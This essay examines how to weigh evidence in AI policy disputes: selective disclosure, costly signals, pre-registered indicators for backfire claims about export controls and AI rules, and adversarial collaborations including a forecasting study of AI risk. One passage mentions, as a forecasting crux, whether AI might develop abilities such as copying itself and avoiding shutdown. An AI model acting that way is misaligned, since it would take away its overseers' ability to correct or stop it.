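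In an invented example, a trade association has surveyed the damage done by a safety rule and scored it from 1 (negligible) to 10 (severe), with every score equally likely beforehand. It wants officials to think the damage is as bad as possible. If officials took silence to mean average damage, 5.5, an association with a score of 6 or more would do better to publish. Silence would then mean a score of 5 or less, which averages 3, so an association with a 4 or 5 would publish too. The remaining scores, 1 to 3, average 2, so an association with a 3 would publish, and then so would one with a 2. Officials could conclude that a silent association has a 1. Milgrom, writing about buyers and sellers, calls the buyer's version of this attitude "extreme skepticism", and it forces disclosure even when no law requires it.

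The result holds only if the salesman can't misreport his facts, revealing them has no drawback beyond its effect on the sale, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (2016) shows that the process stops working when the audience doesn't know whether the speaker has any information. Suppose officials think the association is as likely as not to have done a survey. Silence might then mean there was no survey, so they would treat it as a score of about 4.6, and an association with a score of 4 or less could safely say nothing. An AI company's safety reports raise the same difficulty, since outsiders rarely know which tests the company ran. The company may also have an innocent reason for silence, for instance if publishing a test would teach people how to misuse a model.

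Milgrom also considered a buyer who, like most legislators, has time for only a few facts. The salesman can then show his best ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown.

Accurate evidence can be almost worthless when a speaker with a stake in the dispute has selected it. Suppose a government passes a rule to help small AI companies, and a lobbyist says it has backfired by doubling the share that close each year from 5 to 10 per cent. There are 100 such companies, and legislators hear from the founders of three that closed. If the rule had no effect, the chance of at least three closures would still be 88 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent if the rule doubled the rate. Legislators who initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the rule had doubled the rate should raise their estimate only to about 33 per cent, hardly more than they would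 on the lobbyist's word alone. A count of all the closures would be far more useful. The same reasoning applies to a safety campaigner who presents three alarming incidents from a year in which companies released hundreds of models.

### Admissions and sacrifices

A statement can be strong evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose the company in the earlier table has a 1 per cent chance of publicly denying that the measure backfired if it did, and an 8 per cent chance if it didn't. A denial is then eight times as likely if the measure didn't backfire, so it cuts the listener's estimate of the probability that it did from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. Young and de-Wit note that earlier experiments found speakers more persuasive when they took positions that listeners expected them to oppose.

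Christiano spoke against his own interest when he said he was probably among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, since he had reason to play down his role. But listeners can easily misjudge where a speaker's interest lies. An executive who says that his product might be catastrophic seems to speak against his interest, but the warning may also advertise what the product can do. A speaker can also admit something small to gain credibility for a larger claim, and some audiences reward criticism of one's own side, as Ngo's readers on LessWrong did.

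Saying that one is sincere is much weaker evidence of sincerity than making a sacrifice, because an insincere speaker can say it just as easily. Economists study such sacrifices under the name of signalling. Milgrom describes Michael Spence's theory that talented workers get more education to show employers their talent. This works only if less talented workers find the same education harder or less worthwhile. Likewise, a sacrifice shows sincerity only if an insincere person would be much less willing to make it.

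Suppose one sincere safety researcher in ten would resign over a company's conduct, but only one insincere researcher in a hundred would. A listener who starts out 50 per cent confident that a researcher is sincere should become 91 per cent confident if she resigns. If she stays, the listener's confidence should fall only to 48 per cent, since most sincere researchers stay too. Resigning can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity even though staying is very weak evidence of insincerity. Critics who point out that hardly anyone has resigned from Anthropic often overlook this.

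A sacrifice shows only what someone believes. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic, which makes it very likely that he fears catastrophe. But people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs, so how much his fear counts as evidence that catastrophe is likely depends on what he knows and how well he reasons.

### Rules for both sides

Listeners discount claims from people with a stake in the outcome, so speakers on both sides should disclose what they stand to gain. This applies to a chip seller with lost sales and to a charity director who hopes for donations from Anthropic's founders. Opponents can abuse this rule by treating a disclosure as a disqualification, which punishes people for being honest. They can also keep demanding more disclosure, and a determined opponent will always find something because, as The Trinity Forum's *Political discourse and impugning motives*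 observes, nobody has untainted motives. Speakers need only name the employers, funders, investments and close personal ties that bear on the claim, and the same should be asked of everyone.

A critic should also answer the strongest version of an argument, because refuting a weak one shows little about the measure. After Swoboda and colleagues refuted a distraction argument that required four effects, an opponent could still defend a simpler argument that required only one. But an opponent can claim after every refutation that the critic missed the strongest version. To prevent this, the person making the argument should say in advance which version they hold and what would count against it. A critic who invents a stronger version should also answer the original, or its supporters can fairly say that nobody has addressed their argument.

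People struggle to hold welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard of proof because they notice flaws more readily in studies whose conclusions they dislike. They can check for this bias by imagining that the same study had reached the opposite conclusion. A safety advocate who accepts a rough estimate of how much a pause would help should accept an equally rough estimate of how much harm it would do.

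Cigarette companies abused this rule when they answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Someone who wants nothing to change can defeat every proposal, while appearing impartial, by demanding near-certainty from everyone. The remedy is to estimate the probability separately from making the decision. Two people can agree that a test requirement has a 20 per cent chance of backfiring and still disagree about whether that is low enough to go ahead. They may reasonably demand different odds for different decisions, but they shouldn't change how they read the evidence to suit the decision they want.

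The philosopher Sidney Hook proposed the most frequently quoted rule about motives in *The Ethics of Controversy* (1954), which told disputants to answer an opponent's arguments before impugning the opponent's motives, even when the motives deserve it. He also said that nobody should criticise motives without independent evidence about them. That would stop Tom from calling the commentator biased merely for disagreeing with him. Yap's point is another reason to answer the arguments first, since an audience that has already heard the attack may not judge the argument fairly even if it knows the attack is irrelevant.

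A well-funded speaker could exploit Hook's rule by producing arguments faster than critics can answer them, so that they never get to discuss his motives. The rule also makes little sense when the speaker has offered no argument. If an executive says only that a law will drive his company abroad, listeners have just his word for it, so his interest is relevant from the start. The same is true if he relies on data that nobody else can see. Critics should then say that they are questioning his word or his selection of evidence, and that they haven't shown he is wrong. The case against KPMG's tobacco estimates is persuasive because critics could point to a change in its counting method as well as to the companies that paid for the work.

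## Stating a backfire claim so that it can be tested

Hook's rule is that critics should answer an argument before they discuss who is making it, but many backfire claims are too vague to answer. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asked its American panel of economists whether export controls on semiconductor technology would "substantially raise China's presence in the industry" over ten years. The Clark Center's *Chip War* reports that 63 per cent agreed, 33 per cent were uncertain and 4 per cent disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The question did not define "substantially" or "presence", so in ten years two economists could accept the same figures for Chinese chip production and still disagree about who was right.

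### What to fix in advance

Anyone testing a backfire claim has to settle seven things before the results come in. The right-hand column shows how critics of the chip controls might settle them. The figures in it are invented.

| What to fix | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Export controls" | American controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines in force on 1 January 2027 |
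| Outcome | China's "presence" | Computing power that Chinese companies gain in a year, from every source |
| Comparison | None | What they would have gained if Washington had allowed sales of chips one generation behind the best |
| Date | "Over ten years" | Calendar year 2030 |
| Threshold | "Substantially" | At least 10 per cent more than in the comparison |
| Judge | Nobody | Three analysts, acceptable to both sides, who publish their method in 2027 |
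| Concession | None | At 10 per cent more, supporters accept that the controls backfired by 2030; at 10 per cent less, critics accept that they didn't |

The result of a test can depend on which outcome is measured. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls are really about AI, so analysts should judge them by the gap in computing power and not by how many chips China makes. That gap can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. If American companies have 1,000 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 100, and five years later they have 3,000 and 500, the difference has grown from 900 units to 2,500, but the ratio has fallen from ten to six. Both sides could then claim to have been right.

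A good threshold excludes successes that don't matter. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked about Chinese lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Its *China's Lithography Leap* lists two questions. The first is whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce a deep-ultraviolet machine able to process at least 140 wafers an hour. The second is whether, before 2030, one would produce or sell a more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machine able to process 90 an hour. The required speeds exclude laboratory prototypes. An analyst at SemiAnalysis used a looser threshold in March 2026, predicting that China would have "pre-commercial" extreme-ultraviolet tools by 2030. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that the Dutch manufacturer ASML had tools that fit that description from 2006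 to 2019.

RAND's questions were precise, but they didn't compare outcomes with and without the controls. If a Chinese company had built the faster machine in time, critics could have said that the controls pushed the company to build it, and supporters could have said that the machine would have arrived sooner without them.

The judge matters most when nobody can look up the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). It asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, then reported their answers as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out the mistake. A panellist who was certain that 23 per cent would choose "rapid" and the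 rest "moderate" would answer 23 per cent, but would see no chance of most of the panel choosing "rapid". The institute corrected its report (*Introducing LEAP*, comments).

Concessions are easier to agree on if they are stated as probabilities. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that only about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so many of them would not be very surprised by either result. Suppose a critic of the controls thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will reach some threshold by 2030, and a supporter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. If China reaches it, an observer who had trusted both equally should become 78 per cent confident in the critic's account. If China doesn't, that confidence should fall to 27 per cent. If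 both sides gave an indicator the same probability, such as 60 per cent, the result would not change the observer's confidence in either account.

### Pre-registration

A pre-registered indicator is a measurement and a threshold that people publish before they know the result. The practice comes mainly from medicine. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the idea of a registry for all clinical trials to a letter that Thomas Chalmers published in 1977. In 1986 John Simes showed why a registry mattered when he pooled trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer and reached a different conclusion from the registered trials than from the published ones.

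Trial registration gained political force from a scandal in 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding unfavourable results about giving its antidepressant Paxil to children. An internal memo from 1998 had called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the company hadn't shown the drug to work in children. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and the World Health Organization launched an international platform for it in 2006.

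Registration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome study, because outsiders know it exists. It also makes it harder to switch outcomes. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* cites an examination of Danish trials approved in 1994 and 1995, in which researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome in 62 per cent of cases. The same thing can easily happen in policy disputes. An opponent of a law who follows ten unrelated indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking bad by accident, has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If he mentions only that one, his audience can't tell that he checked nine others.

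*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) describes the underlying error as mistaking postdiction for prediction. People can use existing observations to form a hypothesis, but they need new ones to test it.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 57 per cent of them found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered, and 8 per cent of them found such a benefit. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in heart research, such as having fewer promising new drugs, could have contributed to the drop. The later trials provide better evidence, because 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit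 on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, their researchers might have presented that as the main result.

Registration does little good if it is vague. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, 2024) studied 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration by itself stopped researchers from adjusting an analysis until it gave a significant result. Trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less such adjustment. Ledgerwood (*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, 2018) explains that registering the direction of an effect makes a theory clearer, while registering the analysis limits false positives.

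Think tanks tend to predict only the direction of a change. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wrote that the gap in AI capability between the United States and China "should widen" if technical trends held and chip controls increasingly hindered China. A year later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier. A critic could call the prediction a failure, but CNAS could fairly answer that one model isn't a trend, or that the controls had not yet taken full effect.

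### Indicators for three disputes

The indicators below are for claims that earlier sections examined. The thresholds are only suggestions. Both sides expect the same result on the last indicator for each claim, so it can't help decide between them, even though it looks relevant.

| Claim | Indicator | If the critics are right | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules protect the largest firms | Entry: number of developers just below $500 million in revenue | Unusually many stay there | No cluster |
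| | Funding for developers just above $500 million, relative to those just below | Falls by at least a tenth after the law | Changes by less than a tenth |
| | Yearly compliance cost for a developer with $600 million in revenue | At least 1 per cent of revenue | Below 0.1 per cent |
| | Combined market share of the three largest developers | Rises | Rises |
| Export controls give China more computing power | Computing power China gains in 2030, compared with an estimate without controls | Higher | Lower |
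| | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's in 2027 | Above 4 per cent | About 2 per cent |
| | Huawei's output of AI chips | Rises | Rises |
| Warnings of doom distract from present harms | Concern about biased hiring software among people who have read warnings, compared with people who haven't | Lower | The same or higher |
| | Support for a bill against such software, in the same groups | At least 3 points lower | The same or higher |
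| | Concern about extinction, in the same groups | Higher | Higher |

Critics often cite the growing market share of the largest developers, but Amodei, who supports rules, also thinks AI tends to concentrate power. Similarly, McGuire defends the chip controls and still forecasts rising output at Huawei. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is only an early sign of how much total computing power China may have, but analysts can estimate that share years before 2030.

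Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, and mostly found no drop in concern about those harms. Measuring support for a specific bill would test what critics fear more directly, because legislators care more about whether voters want a law than about how they rate a danger out of ten. Reliably detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in support would require about 4,400 people in each group. A poll that makes people divide 100 points among several dangers would be unsuitable, because anyone persuaded to give extinction more points must give other dangers fewer, even if they are as worried about those dangers as before.

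Most of these indicators test only one step of a backfire argument. A cluster of developers just below $500 million would support the claim that the law holds challengers back, but it would not test LeCun's larger claim that concentration makes AI more dangerous. Critics should say which step an indicator tests, and supporters shouldn't conclude that the whole policy works because one step of the argument against it fails a test.

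### Finding a comparison

Companies just above and just below a legal threshold often make a good comparison, because they are similar in most respects but the law treats them differently. The state laws on frontier developers create such a threshold at $500 million in revenue. Very few developers are near it, so a study might have to rely on three or four companies, and one bad product could account for the whole difference between the two groups. Companies can also choose to stay below the threshold. That would be evidence that the law is a burden, but it would also make the groups less alike.

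Researchers can also compare states with and without a law. If investment in AI start-ups fell by 12 per cent in California after a new law and by 9 per cent in similar states without one, the law might account for the other 3 points. This assumes that investment would have changed at the same rate in all the states without the law, which researchers can partly check against earlier years. The method suits laws that apply only to local companies, but it works badly for SB 53, because a developer based in Texas is still subject to the law if it does business in California. Researchers could still use the method to study where companies put their offices and staff.

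Laws that start on different dates can also help test a backfire claim. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's law follows in January 2027, with audits a year after that. If audits hurt challengers, developers just above the $500 million threshold should fall behind exempt ones around 2028, not in 2026, when only California's disclosure duties applied. But companies prepare early, and many will adopt one set of procedures for the whole country, so some of the effect may appear sooner.

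A national export policy allows no such comparison, because it applies to all of China at once and no other country is similar enough to serve as a control. The effects of individual policy changes are also hard to isolate. In November 2026, Nvidia's halt to Hopper shipments and Washington's limits on remote access came two days apart. If Huawei's orders jump in 2027, nobody will be able to say with confidence which one caused the increase.

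The best substitute for seeing what would have happened under the other policy is a forecast of it, published before the result is known. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a method for turning broad scenarios into measurable quantities, having a crowd forecast them, and comparing the forecasts with a projection of past trends. Supporters and critics of the controls could each publish two figures for China's computing power in 2030, one with the controls and one without. The actual figure in 2030 would test the forecast for whichever policy Washington follows. The other forecast would remain a guess, but neither side could revise it after seeing the result. If a side's tested forecast proved badly wrong, people would also have a reason to doubt its untested one.

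### Reviews, panels and forecasting platforms

Some laws already require reviews that could test these claims. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to report on the law by August 2028 and every four years after that, and to consider how many companies have entered the market and how many of them are small or medium-sized. This count is close to the entry indicator, but the law sets no baseline or failure threshold. In California, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on the state law's definitions are due from January 2027, when the state's emergency office must also start publishing summaries of reported safety incidents. A rise in reported incidents would be another result both sides expect, because companies report more incidents when they have to. None of these reviews had produced a finding on a backfire claim by early December 2026.

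The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government issued an order against Anthropic's newest models, but it didn't count because the models were already out. The institute could decide this quickly because it had written down its criterion, but someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all might think the question had missed the most important case.

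The same survey includes forecasts that could form part of a backfire argument. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a measure would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk if it made rapid progress 10 points more likely and slow progress 10 points less likely. But rapid progress may coincide with other differences, such as more careless companies, so speed may not cause the whole gap. The experts were also not asked how any particular law would affect the speed of progress.

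Forecasting platforms have mostly asked whether governments would adopt policies, and seldom what the policies would do. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one question on whether Congress would pass a substantive AI law before 2026 and another on whether Washington would expand its export controls in 2025. With 26 days left, forecasters gave the AI law a 1 per cent chance. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) came closer to measuring an effect. It concerned the share of the leading equipment makers' revenue that would come from China in 2021, but it resolved in May 2022, five months before the first package of chip controls, so it can serve only as a baseline.

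The deadline for China's deep-ultraviolet machine has also passed, but RAND had announced that it wouldn't score either lithography question. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* later compared the crowd's forecasts with those of a group of experts. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same title (2026). Only one of the two deadlines has passed, so this is very little evidence about which group to trust. The platform has since closed, leaving a read-only archive, so anyone who registers a claim for 2030 should also arrange for someone to judge it then.

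The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a larger record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. Conditional markets, in which people bet on an outcome with and without a policy, are an attempt to forecast the policy's effects directly.

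### Publishing one's cruxes

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes something similar for individuals. People making complicated decisions would publish their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their conclusions if proved false. Later, they would either admit that events had disproved those cruxes or announce that they had changed them. He prefers individual statements because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention to keep Anthropic from advancing AI capabilities, its employees and the alignment community could have responded properly when the company began to push the frontier.

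A researcher joining Anthropic in 2022 might have written: "I expect Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. If it releases the most capable model on two public indexes, I will leave or explain why I am staying." Anyone could have checked that, but Ngo's own example is much harder to check. He believes that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity, and he invites readers to see whether he keeps to that standard. However, his readers disagree about who has integrity, and he gives no result that would show the belief to be wrong.

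People can also evade his rule by announcing a new crux shortly before the old one fails. Readers can partly deal with this by keeping old statements and noticing how often someone's cruxes change just before they would have failed. A harder problem is that candour exposes people to criticism. Christiano published estimates of the harm his work on RLHF might have done, and critics, including Ngo, then criticised them in detail. Ngo names several equally influential people who have published no such retrospective, which leaves their critics with much less to examine. Funders and employers could correct this imbalance by asking everyone they support to state their cruxes.

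### What can still go wrong

Once people know that an indicator will decide a dispute, some will try to influence it. A developer that wants a law repealed could count unrelated legal bills as compliance costs, and one that wants to keep the law could leave out its engineers' time. Huawei might exaggerate its output to impress customers or hide it to avoid further restrictions. Using several indicators from different sources makes this harder, provided that both sides agree beforehand how to combine them, because otherwise each will emphasise the indicators that support its case.

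When a backfire is expected to be slow, a critic may be tempted to keep postponing the deadline. If she predicted that export controls would backfire by 2030, she can say in 2031 that it will take until 2035. She may be right, since chip factories take years to build. But she should have named some sign that would appear earlier, such as Huawei's output doubling every year, and she should lower her confidence if it didn't appear. Governments also rarely leave a policy unchanged for that long. If Washington rewrites the controls in 2028, the original test may never be completed, so both sides need to decide at the start which changes would cancel it.

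Fixing the comparison in advance prevents people from changing it later, but doesn't make them agree on it. Ngo complains that the overhang argument is in one sense "unfalsifiable", because its defenders can always imagine an alternative worse than what happened. Critics of a measure can just as easily imagine a better one. If the two sides can't agree on one alternative, they can at least register one each and report the result against both.

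Many of the most bitter disputes concern the past. No measurement in 2030 will show whether the race to AGI would have started without OpenAI, or how soon another company would have released a chatbot like ChatGPT. But people can still make predictions about evidence they haven't seen. Lawsuits sometimes open private records, as Musk's did with Brockman's notes. Before anyone reads Google's staffing plans from 2018 to 2020, those who think OpenAI started the race and those who think it was coming anyway could each write down how many people they expect to find working on large language models. A small team would favour the view that OpenAI started the race, though Google might still have expanded the team the following year.

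## Adversarial collaboration between the two sides

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about how a study will come out design it together and agree what each result would mean before they collect any data. When opponents register their predictions separately, each side can choose a test that suits it and reject the other's as unfair.

### Kahneman's protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the critiques, replies and rejoinders that scholars publish against each other. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, applied it to a dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral arbiter. They called the method new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had done something similar with Gary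 Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people are more committed to goals they helped to set.

Their advice to other scholars has eight steps:

1. Instead of attacking a rival's paper, propose a joint study. If the disagreement is deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, who settles disputes and collects the data.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
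3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, repeat that work as part of the first study.
4. Accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
5. Publish together. Those who still disagree write separate comments of a fixed length.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines.
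8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about why people make an error when judging Linda, an imaginary woman who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination as a student. One group estimates how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers. Another estimates how many are "bank tellers and feminists", and often gives a higher number, which is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fits a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. He predicted that the error would disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

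In the first experiment, participants also answered an unrelated question about how many of the women were teachers. Hertwig removed that question in his extra experiment. In his own, Kahneman asked about five unrelated groups and had participants rank all the groups first.

| Average estimate, out of 100 women | First experiment | Hertwig's | Kahneman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
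| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment and in his own but failed in Hertwig's, a result Kahneman called a "complete surprise". Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes don't rely on the stereotype. But in separate comments, Kahneman wrote that two of the experiments had conclusively ruled out Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people and found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

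The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since argued that science would correct itself better if more scholars worked this way. In slides for the American Society for Nutrition, Clark (2022) cites evidence that scholars' theories and politics affect how they judge research, and that they adjust methods and analyses to get the conclusions they prefer. If both sides have to approve the method, neither can adjust it alone. The procedure has also been used on politically charged questions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two pre-registered studies, with 6,181 participants in total, of three rival hypotheses about how political ideology affects people's willingness to update their beliefs. But professors who lose an argument about ideology don't usually lose a market or an election as a result, as parties to an AI policy dispute might.

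### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium ran a much larger adversarial collaboration on two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself and places that network mostly at the back of the cortex.

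Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Leading defenders of both theories endorsed the predictions, and six laboratories with no commitment to either theory were to run the experiments. The defenders and the neutral researchers also agreed on which results would count as a pass or a failure, and which predictions mattered most to each theory.

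Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in Nature in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

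| What the theories disagree about | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | Prefrontal cortex held its category, but showed little sign of which way it faced | Back of the cortex held both |
| What happens while the picture is in view | Predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears; the second was missing | Predicted activity at the back for as long as it stays; passed, though few electrodes showed this |
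| Which areas act in step | Predicted brief links with the prefrontal cortex; absent on the agreed measure, present on an exploratory one | Predicted lasting links within the back of the cortex; found only brief ones |

The missing second burst is the most damaging result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the relevant prefrontal regions recorded the predicted pattern, but the same analysis found it at ten sites elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory's failure is less certain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the lasting links it predicted should have appeared.

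The consortium declined to name a winner, and each camp published its own interpretation with the results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that workspace theorists have also published a separate reading of the data. The collaboration did not end hostility in the wider field. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as acrimonious at times, with a particularly low point in 2023. But *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories again in animals, and the scientists involved include defenders of each.

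Ferrante and colleagues point out that the experiments tested only the part of each theory about where and how the brain produces consciousness. A theorist could revise that part and keep the mathematics. Similarly, if complying with an AI law turned out to be cheap, a critic who had predicted high costs could say instead that the law hurts start-ups by making their customers nervous. She might be right, but her claim about costs would still have failed, and the new claim would need its own test.

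### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried the method on AI risk. It published the findings in 2024 and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

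| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent over eight weeks | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The worried experts' median fell by five points, but argument doesn't explain the whole drop. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

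Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 per cent, and the worried experts 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts took as their starting point the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

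The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people argue about constantly, were not strong cruxes.

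Measuring the gap in percentage points hides how far a sceptic might move. In an example from the institute, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent would raise it to 3.4 per cent if some event happened and lower it to 0.4 per cent if it didn't. The higher estimate is more than eight times the lower, but both are more than 20 points below that of someone at 25 per cent. The sceptic might still support the same precautions as that person. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

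Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would point to new evidence. The reason could also be a wish to conform, which would make it harder for a member of any close community to concede a point alone.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried experts 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that in later research, superforecasters and specialists had so far been relatively aligned on AI's narrower biological and cyber risks and on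 safeguards against them. He was answering critics of spending on forecasting, and some of the research was still private. Specialists in biology are also a different group from people chosen for their fear of extinction. Still, backfire disputes are more like questions about how well a safeguard works than questions about the chance of extinction by 2100.

### Common ground between two forecasts

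In April 2025 two widely read essays made opposite predictions about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described AI that automates AI research and then transforms the world within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any.

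In November the two groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. The article lists eleven points of agreement. Both groups thought AI systems would probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, yet might still fail in 2029 at simple jobs such as booking a flight. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems, and governments to watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

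Their long-term forecasts remained far apart. *AI 2027*'s three signatories to the statement gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The groups also disagreed about whether automating AI research would cause explosive progress or only move the bottleneck elsewhere, and how far benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. They promised to keep developing measures that would show early which future was coming.

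The statement reported no experiment and had no arbiter with power over the result, so it met only part of Kahneman's protocol. The forecasts the two groups share can't show which group understands AI better, and both may be wrong. The statement is more useful for policy, because it shows that people can support disclosure and audits, which California and Illinois now require of large developers, without agreeing about superintelligence. But the signatories didn't examine whether such rules favour the largest firms, and nobody who opposes the rules signed.

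Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants seem to have understood each other's views and still disagreed. Opponents may therefore need new evidence more than another explanation of each other's views.

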